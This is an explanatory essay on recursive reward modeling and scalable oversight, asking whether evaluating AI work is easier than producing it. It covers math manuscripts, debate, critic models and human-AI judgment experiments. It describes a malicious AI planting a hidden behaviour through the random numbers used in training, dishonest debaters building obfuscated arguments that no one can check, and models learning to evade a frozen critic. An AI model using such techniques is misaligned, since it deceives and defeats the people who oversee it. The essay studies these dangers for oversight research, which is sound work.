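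Kirgis and colleagues read this as a sign of a "generator-verifier gap", meaning that the AI system judged research better than it did research. They add an important caveat. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. (One outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.)

Mathematics should be an easier test for the premise, since a proof is written so that others can check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving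 problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

It isn't clear who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

OpenAI estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. Human experts typically need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. People were therefore much slower at judging the proofs than the model was at producing them. This doesn't refute the premise if the premise compares evaluation and generation by the same worker, or by workers of similar ability. Leike's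 2022 version claims an advantage for people with assistants over "similarly smart" AI systems. But the human's speed is what matters for a training process that relies on human judgment.

Machines can do part of the checking. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. For an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, Mint reports that OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find a solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalize and verify it.

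Even then, someone has to confirm that the Lean code proves what the paper claims. According to Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the code for the Navier–Stokes result didn't match the paper's proof. Hansen thought the code contained a different solution, so the mismatch probably didn't invalidate the result.

The other 58% of the main results depended on slower methods. OpenAI had already warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published that February, that the correctness of research-level proofs is "hard to establish without expert review". By contrast, every result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with Lean code. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the 722 manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He also expected some errors, possibly serious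 ones, and worried mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

### Verifier's law

These cases fit what Jason Wei calls verifier's law, that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for a task to be verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a checker can handle many at once, its verdicts closely track quality, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. Proving a theorem in Lean meets or nearly meets the first four conditions, while writing a research paper meets few of the five.

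A reward model helps with speed, scale and grading, but not with accuracy or with agreement about what counts as good research. In recursive reward modeling, any improvement in the ratings has to come from the assistants.

Wei bases the law largely on the benchmarks that AI systems have mastered, and he notes that tests without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This evidence may therefore partly reflect which tests researchers chose to build. Still, Wei explains that doing some of the work in advance can make a task easier to verify. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but someone who has first written a thorough set of tests can check any number of programs quickly. Developers could make an assistant's job easier in the same way, provided they can run the code.

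### Results that resist checking

Leike's 2022 essay names tasks for which the premise fails. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is your signature. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Unlike the diet, these are cases in which even a *correct* result is easy to produce. The producer knows something that the finished object doesn't reveal, such as the encryption key. Given the key, a judge could check the picture easily, so a user can sometimes rescue the premise by making the agent hand over what it knows. (An agent may also know things that it can't explain or won't reveal.)

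The alignment researcher John Wentworth has offered a counterexample from computer science. Anyone can write a program that halts, or eventually stops running. But no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so generating an example is easier than verifying one.

Christiano replied that the same is true of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a 12-inch pile is easy, but checking a pile that is barely over six inches takes a very precise instrument. The person who asked for the pile doesn't have to settle the borderline case, though, and can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a user who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

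This reply works when the user notices that a case is doubtful. An adversary would look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't. Christiano answered that somebody else could then point out the trick. It may be extremely hard to tell whether software has a security flaw, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, and AI systems could write such reports.

Relying on reports of flaws has two problems. First, confirming each report doesn't establish that no flaws remain, which is again the "for every *y*" part of the formula. Second, if some real flaws were too hard for people to confirm even after someone pointed them out, people would mostly fail to recognize them as flaws, so the lack of well-known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

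Leike also warns that outputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to produce. In his hypothetical example, a malicious AI system writes code for training another model and plants a hidden behavior in that model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible could read every line and miss the problem.

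Leike leaves open whether evaluating code is easier than writing it when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it. A reviewer who suspects that a program could break out of its test environment can't just run it to find out. In that case, Leike thinks, it could be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavioral property. As with the halting programs, a user can demand simpler code, but Wei's method of checking programs with a set of tests no longer works.

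Wentworth's 2024 essay extends the objection to ordinary purchases. He claims that if he researched an item in his house in depth, such as his desk, water bottle or refrigerator, he would usually find it bad in ways that he hadn't noticed but that made his life worse. Since buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment work to AI systems, because they won't know what to pay attention to, and he expects recursive delegation to add to the difficulty. He thinks Christiano is almost certainly wrong about how easy verification is, but that handing most alignment work to AI systems still has some real chance of success.

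A commenter objects that Wentworth sets the bar too high, since a buyer has little time to spend on each purchase and can still gain a great deal from products that fall short of ideal. This seems right about shopping. Leike and Wentworth reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of product partly because Leike focuses on a shopper's ability to tell which of two phones is better, and Wentworth on the shopper's failure to notice what is wrong with both. Reward modeling can learn from a shopper's comparisons, but the agent will have no reason to fix a fault that never affects a rating.

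### Accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones

In an online discussion of automated alignment research, Leike separated two claims that people often treat as one. The stronger claim is that people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He thought this was unlikely, though he wasn't certain it would be false for the first AI systems that do useful alignment research. If it were true, plain reward modeling should be enough, in principle, to train such a system. The weaker claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

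He also considered it much more important to reject bad proposals than to recognize every good one. A user who wrongly rejects nine out of ten good proposals can run the system longer to get more, but one who accepts bad proposals may act on them.

A user can judge most proposals correctly, with far less effort than it took to produce them, and still accept mostly flawed ones. Suppose that 1 proposal in 100 is sound, and that the user accepts every sound one and rejects 90% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 proposals, the user accepts the sound one and about 10 flawed ones, so only about 9% of the accepted proposals are sound. To raise that share to 90%, the user would have to reject about 99.9% of the flawed ones. Training makes the problem worse if the agent learns which flaws the user misses.

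### What the recursion adds

Even if the premise holds for a given task, training a chain of agents on it requires at least six more things:

1. Each assistance task is simpler than the task it serves. The premise covers "many" tasks, but here every link in the chain has to satisfy it, including tasks that consist of evaluating something. An assistant that looks for flaws in a sound plan is close to answering a yes-or-no question, and a dishonest argument may spread its flaw over so many steps that the assistant can't find it.
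2. The chain reaches something that a person can judge unaided, and does so in an affordable number of levels.
3. The person can combine the partial results. The AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues listed many of the right faults without making clear which ones were decisive.
4. The breakdown leaves nothing out. Leike and colleagues warn that if the user forgets to assess some aspect, the agent may change it in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one agent propose a breakdown and another point out what is missing, but the user then depends on the second agent to notice every omission.
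5. The assistants are trustworthy. The premise is about difficulty, and an agent that could easily give honest help may still give misleading help.
6. Errors stay bounded from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues hope for an argument like mathematical induction, in which each aligned agent makes it possible to train another, but this fails if small errors add up along the way.

A simple calculation illustrates the requirement about the number of levels. Treat difficulty as a single number, and let 1 be the most difficult thing that the user can judge unaided. The task has difficulty 10. Assume that evaluating anything is *r* times as hard as doing it, with the same *r* throughout. Evaluating the task then has difficulty 10*r*. If that is still above 1, an assistant has to help, and evaluating the assistant's work has difficulty 10*r*². After *n* levels the difficulty is 10*r*ⁿ, and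 the chain can stop once this is no greater than 1. For *r* below 1, this gives

*n* ≥ ln 10 / ln(1/*r*).

With *r* = 0.5, the difficulties are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, so the chain needs four levels. The table shows the number of levels for other values of *r* and for a task 100 times beyond the user's ability.

| *r* | Levels if the task is 10 times beyond the user | Levels if it is 100 times beyond |
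|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 459 |
| 1 | Never | Never |

If *r* is small, a much harder task doesn't need many more levels. But as *r* approaches 1, the number of levels grows without limit, even though evaluation is easier than generation at every step. Leike thought an expert could break down three to five levels by hand. Bridging a tenfold gap requires an *r* of at most 0.46 with three levels, or 0.63 with five. If each evaluation has two parts and no two branches share a helper, four levels contain 30 helper tasks, and 22 levels contain about 8.4 million.

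The relevant *r* is the time needed for an evaluation accurate enough to train on, divided by the time needed to produce the work. In the peer-review figures, 12 hours of reviewing for 1,000 hours of writing gives *r* = 0.012, which is far below these limits and would let a single level bridge a gap of more than 80 times. But the reviewers' verdicts matched another committee's only modestly more often than chance, so 0.012 is probably too low. For the judges in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who had spent months researching the question before they graded anything, *r* may have been close to 1 or even higher.

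The calculation also assumes that *r* is the same at every level of the recursion. The premise doesn't guarantee this, and *r* could rise or fall each time the user splits an evaluation into smaller ones.

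## Does evaluation stay easier when it is broken into parts?

Splitting an evaluation helps the user only if the smaller judgments together cover the whole result. Otherwise, Leike and colleagues warn, the agent may push the unassessed aspects in an arbitrary direction.

In many cases, training would make an unrated property worse. Suppose an agent that designs computer chips receives ratings for speed, heat and cost, but nobody thinks to rate how long the chips last. The agent can gain speed by driving the circuits harder, which wears them out sooner, so training would steadily shorten the chips' life. If lifetime had no connection with the rated properties, it might change in either direction.

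### Checking the list of aspects

As a remedy, Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent, A2, propose the list of aspects and another, A1, look for omissions. This works well when A1 finds an omission, such as the chip's lifetime, because anyone can see that it matters once A1 has mentioned it.

The difficulty comes when A1 has nothing to add. "Nothing is missing" is a yes-or-no answer, and the user could confirm it only by thinking through everything that might matter. A third agent could search for omissions that A1 overlooked, but if it found none, the user would still have to confirm that nothing was missing.

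In practice, the regress can stop without a proof that the list is complete. If A1 earns a reward for every real omission it finds, matches A2's knowledge of the subject, and finds nothing, the user has some reason to trust the list. Developers could estimate how strong that reason is by deleting aspects from good lists and counting how often A1 finds the omission.

Leike and colleagues also suggest judging a breakdown by later real-world outcomes. If a batch of chips failed after two years, the user would learn that the list should have included lifetime. But this evidence comes late, and delayed effects are one reason the user needs assistants.

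### Flaws that no single part contains

Evaluating every part separately can still miss a flaw in how the parts fit together. Suppose the heroine of a fantasy novel nearly drowns in chapter 3 because she never learned to swim, then escapes in chapter 31 by swimming across a river. An assistant that reads only chapter 31 can spot a misspelled name but not this contradiction. An assistant that summarizes the plot might catch it, if the summary of chapter 3 kept a detail that looked minor at the time. Comparing every pair of chapters in a 40-chapter novel takes 780 comparisons, and some contradictions only appear when three chapters are compared together.

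Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe a similar problem in debates they ran between people. A dishonest debater could make several claims that were each correct but misleading as a set. The debate then continued with just one of the claims, so the honest debater had nothing false to attack. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which overall answer was better, given everything said in that round. A user could add a similar check wherever an evaluation splits, by asking whether the whole is sound if all its parts are. But the user would be relying on reports about the parts, and would miss the contradiction in the novel if the summaries had already left out that the heroine can't swim.

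In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied language models in the same position as the assistant with chapter 31. They asked models to find errors in text, and varied whether the models could see the material that the text had to be consistent with. In one case, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to say. A judge model that saw only this reply approved it in all three runs. When the same judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

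On one dataset, three judges without the source scored between 0.565 and 0.587 for balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5. With the source, the same judges scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, yet the best judge without the source did much worse than the worst judge with it. So a more capable assistant can't be expected to make up for missing evidence when an evaluation is split into parts that withhold it.

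When Kumar and colleagues gave the judges only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges still found 98% as many errors as with the full text. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the source with a plausible but wrong document did more damage, raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Anyone splitting up an evaluation therefore has to work out which evidence each piece needs, and should probably provide too much rather than too little.

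Bad reports can also make the judged work worse. In a test of instruction following, a model revised its answers using comments from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. The share rose to 87% when the model was only asked to revise, and to 90% when it was given a correct list of its failures. A judge that sees no instructions is an extreme case, but the damage was almost as great in an exploratory run where the judge saw the user's request without the detailed constraints.

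Kumar and colleagues derived many of their predictions from a theory of how machines regulate themselves, and most of the quantitative ones failed. Of the 81 predictions they wrote down in advance and tested, 32 met the standard they had set. The large effect of showing a judge the source doesn't depend on that theory.

### The cost of checking every item

A common way to split an evaluation is to use a rubric, a list of requirements that a judge can check one by one. Even when the list is complete, checking every item may take too much work. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training language models to write accurate biographies. One existing method, which compares every factual claim in every draft with Wikipedia, needed about 439,000 checks with an 8-billion-parameter model and eight-sentence biographies. A complete list is impossible for computer programs,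 because a program might receive an unlimited number of different inputs.

Their alternative rests on a simple identity. Let *R*(*c*) be 1 if the output passes item *c* and 0 if it fails. An output that must pass every item gets the score

∏ *R*(*c*) = min *R*(*c*),

where both the product and the minimum run over all the items. The output is good if and only if its worst item passes, so a judge who could find the worst item would only have to check that one.

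Wu and colleagues trained a second model, the critic, to name an item that the writer's output probably failed. An external checker tested it. The critic earned a reward if the output failed, and the writer earned one if it passed. This resembles the game Leike described, in which one agent proposes a plan and another names its largest weakness. With about 77,000 checks, 88.9% of the claims in the trained writer's biographies were correct, compared with 86.7% for the method that checked everything.

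For programming, the critic proposed test cases. Wu and colleagues report that training used 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million, and that the resulting models scored slightly higher on average (53.2 against 52.3 from one starting model, and 56.6 against 55.9 from another). Much of the reduction came from training on about a tenth as many problems, but the method also used roughly a quarter as many tests per problem.

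The savings depend on a critic that keeps learning. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic in the programming task, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, because the writer learned what the critic tended to check. In the biography task with a smaller model, 82.5% of claims were correct with a frozen critic and 81.7% with a learning one, but the model trained with the frozen critic achieved this by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, while the learning critic raised the number to 21.6. The rubric covered only whether claims were true, not how much a biography told its reader.

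The method also needs a reliable checker. When Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, the trained model was slightly less accurate than before training. They could check the critic's complaints using Wikipedia and test runs. On the tasks that recursive reward modeling is meant for, the user often has no such checker and must judge the critic's complaints alone.

### Is a critique easier to judge than to write?

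*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, by Xueru Wen and colleagues, is probably the most direct test of whether judgment gets easier from one level of critique to the next. They start from the idea that writing a critique is also a form of generation. If evaluation is easier than generation, then judging a critique should be easier than writing it, and judging that judgment should be easier still.

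Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees and gave them 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects, mostly from Chinese examinations. At the lowest level, a person answered a question and explained their answer. At the next level, a person read two such answers, wrote a critique of them and chose an answer. Another person then read the two answers and two critiques, wrote a critique of the critiques and chose an answer. In two subjects, the chain went one level further, to a third-order critique. People were assigned to the levels at random so that the higher levels wouldn't systematically get better judges.

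Accuracy rose with each level of critique. In mathematics from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, accuracy was 66.3% for the original answers, 82.5% after a critique, 90.6% after a critique of critiques, and 93.8% after a third-order critique. In English reading, the other subject with third-order critiques, it rose from 49.1% to 58.1%, 60.9% and 67.2%. People also reported more confidence at the higher levels.

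Results would probably improve with each level even if critiques had no special value, because each level adds more work. A critique of critiques draws on five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and itself. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with two majority votes that took about the same total effort, one among five people who answered the question and one among three people who critiqued the same two answers. The table shows the result of whichever vote did better.

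| Subject | Critique of critiques | Best vote with equal effort | Gain, in questions out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao mathematics | 90.6% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Visual puzzles | 79.7% | 78.1% | 1.0 |
| Civil service reasoning | 85.9% | 84.9% | 0.7 |
| English reading | 60.9% | 60.8% | 0.1 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0 |

The gain is smaller than one question in three of the five subjects. It is larger in mathematics, but an accuracy of about 90% on 64 questions has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. The third-order critiques beat the best equal-effort vote by 1.7 questions in mathematics and 2.5 in English. The results favor the recursive method in almost every comparison and are consistent with a real but small advantage over asking more people.

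In mathematics, the people at the higher levels were right 90.6% of the time. A simple tally of the four earlier answers would have been right 81.3% of the time, so they must have used the explanations, their own knowledge of the subject, or both.

We can't tell which from the experiment, because everyone also saw all the earlier work. A person judging two critiques had the question and both original answers, so they could solve the problem directly. The results also measure only whether the final choice was correct, not whether people could tell a good critique from a bad one. The experiment shows that people answer questions better when they can read what others have written about those questions. For the recursion to save effort, a user would need to judge the critiques without redoing the earlier work, and this design doesn't isolate that ability. Withholding the earlier work would isolate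 it, but the judge might then lack the evidence needed to decide.

The time people took gives a rough idea of how quickly difficulty falls. In English reading, people averaged 18.4 minutes for an answer, 17.0 for a critique, 15.8 for a critique of critiques and 14.2 for a third-order critique, so each level took about 0.9 times as long as the one before. In the other subjects, a critique of critiques took between 0.74 and 1.06 times as long as a critique. If each level were 0.93 times as difficult as the one before, reducing difficulty tenfold would take 32 levels. This estimate is too pessimistic, because people at the higher levels were also more accurate and might have reached the same accuracy much faster. Still, these times don't show the large reductions that a short chain would need.

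### When an AI system writes the critiques

Wen and colleagues then replaced the lower levels with an AI system, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The tasks were harder mathematics questions and an English test for university students majoring in English. Participants working alone did worse than the models on both. This setup is closer to what recursive reward modeling needs, since the judge is less skilled than the system that produced the work.

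| Task and model | Model's answers | Person alone | Person reading the answers | Also reading critiques | Also reading critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

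People who read the model's answers did better than they had alone, and better than the model. This is encouraging because it means a weaker judge can add something to a stronger system's work. Further levels added much less. Averaged over the four rows, accuracy was 62.1% with the answers, 64.5% with critiques as well, and 64.1% with critiques of critiques. Adding critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four rows.

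Wen and colleagues also removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, the model sometimes contradicted itself, and a reader who sees two conflicting answers knows that at least one is wrong. A person supervising a real system would also face questions it consistently gets wrong, and those should be harder to evaluate.

When AI models did all the judging, the extra levels usually helped little or not at all. One reason appears in a comparison Wen and colleagues ran with a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model mostly accepted whatever the two earlier outputs agreed on. When both were wrong, it recovered the right answer in fewer than 2% of cases. When only one was right, it reached the correct answer only 52–56% of the time. These are small models from 2024, so the result may not hold for current systems.

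Wen and colleagues suggest that higher levels could help people by moving their attention from details to principles, organizing the material, and turning an absolute judgment into a comparison of two options. Their experiments don't separate these explanations. If the benefit comes mainly from comparing two options, it would depend on the two outputs failing in different ways.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

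Everyone in these experiments was trying to reach the right answer. Barnes and Christiano asked people to argue for wrong answers as well, using physics questions that were hard for the judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that certainly contained an error, although nobody could find it. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater says 8,633 is prime, when it equals 89 × 97. A number that isn't prime always has a factor greater than 1 but no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. The debater therefore splits the argument into two claims, that 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 46 and that it has none from 47 to 92. An honest opponent tries a few divisions, finds 89 and challenges the second claim. After a few more splits, the judge divides 8,633 by 89 and sees that the dishonest debater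 was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits whose factors are far too hard to find by such a search. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how the debate would then go:

1. Both debaters run a quick test, which tells them that the number isn't prime. The test doesn't reveal any factor.
2. The dishonest debater splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor.
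3. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. Finding out which one at every split would amount to factoring the number, so the honest debater has to guess.
4. The dishonest debater splits the chosen interval again, and they continue until a single candidate remains. With two intervals per round, this takes about a thousand rounds.
5. The judge divides by that candidate. It almost certainly isn't a factor, so the dishonest debater appears to have been right.

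The honest debater could instead explain why the quick test is reliable. But that explanation also has many steps, and the dishonest debater can reply that one of them must be wrong without saying which. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

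Barnes and Christiano didn't think this case would defeat a debate, because the two arguments looked so different. An honest debater could probably convince the judge that an error in the explanation of the test would be easy to find. They were more worried about physics, where, for all the questions they had been studying, they could build dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

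Their method for building such arguments works in many subjects. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these claims is wrong. If *A* is false, the first fails, and if *A* is true, the second fails because *F* is false. But a person who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which claim to attack. The debater then defends each claim the same way, with a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

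Someone who knows physics well may still be sure that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the bad step in somebody else's argument for it. Barnes and Christiano point out that expert knowledge often comes from experience with many similar problems and isn't an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

The same thing could happen to an assistant in recursive reward modeling. Suppose an agent submits a long argument that a piece of software is safe. The assistant has good reason to think it isn't, but can't find the faulty step. It can only tell the user that something is wrong somewhere, which a dishonest assistant could also say about a sound argument. With rubrics, the trained critic could usually learn which items to suspect, but here even a highly skilled critic may have no idea where to look.

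### Leike's reply

Leike answers this objection in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He accepts that recursive reward modeling won't work well where the evaluation premise fails, but he doesn't think prime numbers are such a case. An assistant could explain to the user how the quick test works, and the user could accept the test's result as sufficient evidence without having to follow the agent's own breakdown into intervals.

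Leike thinks the harder case is an agent with a reliable "intuition" that it can't support. For example, it might write code that works only if a certain number is prime, but be unable to show that the number is prime. The assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and the user can throw the code away. This protects the user from a deceptive agent, but it also discards the code when the agent's intuition was correct. The user may then have to rely on a slower program or ask people to do the work. Leike thinks that even large losses of this kind might be acceptable for automated alignment research.

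His rule works well when an agent gives no evidence. An obfuscated argument is harder to dismiss this way, because it includes support for every step and may look more thorough than an honest answer. To be safe, the user would have to reject any argument too long to check in full, unless they had another reason to trust it. That would also rule out many of the long, correct arguments that the recursion was meant to make usable.

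### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't need to find the error. One player, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller claims. The other player, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in the same way. This repeats until a human judges one small claim. The prover earns more the further off the estimates were, provided it named the right direction.

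In the large-number example, suppose the possible factors are split into four intervals, and the estimator can determine that exactly one contains a factor, but not which one. It assigns a 75% probability to each claim that an interval contains no factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick an interval without one, and the estimate is then off by 25 percentage points. If the prover splits this interval into four again, the estimates for the new claims are off by only about 6 points. After five rounds, the error is about 0.1 points. The prover therefore earns almost nothing, even though the estimator never found the factor.

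Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this on average against any dishonest prover, using somewhat more computation than the prover. The bound on the extra computation includes the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten, so each round has to be limited to a few claims.

A dishonest estimator could try to defeat a sound argument by giving every part a low probability. An honest prover can overcome this if it knows the answers to the smaller claims and if the argument is *stable*. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. (Their revision of July 2026 corrects an error in the original theorem, which had come from defining stability in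 a different way.)

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the claim is that most did. Errors would have to reverse a quarter of the positive studies to overturn this claim, so ρ = 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, however many studies there are. But a mathematical proof needs every step. For a proof with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100, and even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, it could still be certain that one of them is wrong.

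The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. They also argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments all being right. The prover needs only one stable argument for its claim, and training would reward it for finding one.

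They give the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. The system would then have to supply enough overlapping tests that its case doesn't depend on any one of them. In recursive reward modeling, an assistant could similarly report how much it doubts each part of a result, even if it can't identify an error.

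This is a mathematical result about idealized players, and it doesn't show how many real tasks have stable arguments. Research that combines many independent measurements may often have them. Long proofs and security arguments usually aren't stable, since one bad step can ruin them. For these, the agent would have to present something that the user and the assistants can check in full.

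## Do assistants make human judgment more accurate, and when do they mislead it?

Recursive reward modeling can only work if people judge an output more accurately with an assistant than without one. Researchers can test this without recursion, using one person, one AI assistant and one output to judge. It also matters how accurate the assisted person is compared with an AI system judging alone, because a person who only adds mistakes to the assistant's verdict isn't supervising anything.

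### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran one of the first large tests, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries. In one example, the summary gave the setting of a story about a king as a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the story was set in a video game, since the king was a Minecraft character.

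People then read summaries and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit. The assisted group found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too. In the model's own summaries, people found a flaw 54% of the time alone and 78% of the time with help.

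A longer list of critiques could just mean that people accepted bad suggestions. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked some people to write summaries with a hidden flaw and record what it was. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% of the time without it. The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each critique was valid. The valid share hardly changed (71% with assistance, 73% without), while the average number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, or roughly one extra invalid critique for every two extra valid ones.

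That is probably a good trade for someone looking for flaws, though people missed more than half of the planted flaws even with help. The task was also fairly easy, taking people at most about ten minutes, so the assistant may mainly have made up for hasty reading. Leike, a co-author, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the result had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling. He suggested that either the people weren't very careful or models that aren't very smart can still notice random flaws. If carelessness explains the result, it provides little evidence about tasks beyond a careful person's ability.

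### Critics for computer code

Two years later, another OpenAI team tried a harder task. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in Python code that ChatGPT had written:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and wrote a description of each one. They checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
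2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them.
3. The critic trained on these ratings by ordinary reward modeling.

CriticGPT therefore corresponds to A1, the first agent in the 2018 scheme.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing code alone, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made on its own. The second comparison is closer to ordinary use, although it only covers errors that a person had already caught once.

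McAleese and colleagues then gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a starting point, which they could cut, edit or extend. The contractors mainly filtered it, deleting comments more often than they added them. Their critiques covered serious problems more completely than those of contractors working alone, but no more completely than CriticGPT's own. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of unassisted contractors.

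In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates what a critique adds to a review, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed a false critique. Still, the test suggests that a critic can direct people to answers that are worth reviewing again.

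McAleese and colleagues did not train a code-writing model on the assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve training, and warned that this assumption could fail if critics introduce consistent biases.

### When the AI system does better alone

In the code experiments, people at least removed some of the critic's false claims. In other experiments, people working with an AI system have done worse than the system alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If the people were better than the system, the combination usually beat both. If the system was better, the people usually pulled it down. (For the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, the review found no overall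 effect in either direction.)

Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people on questions that required specialist knowledge of contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, or the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each person answered four two-option questions. They first guessed on their own, then questioned an OpenAI model from 2023, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the model was usually right, but not that its answer was correct for exactly three of their four questions.

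People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterward. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so anyone who copied its answers would have done better than the average participant.

A short calculation shows what a person has to do to improve on an AI system's verdicts. Let *p* be the probability that the system is right. Let *a* be the probability that the person is right when the system is right, and *b* the probability that the person is right when the system is wrong. The person's accuracy is then

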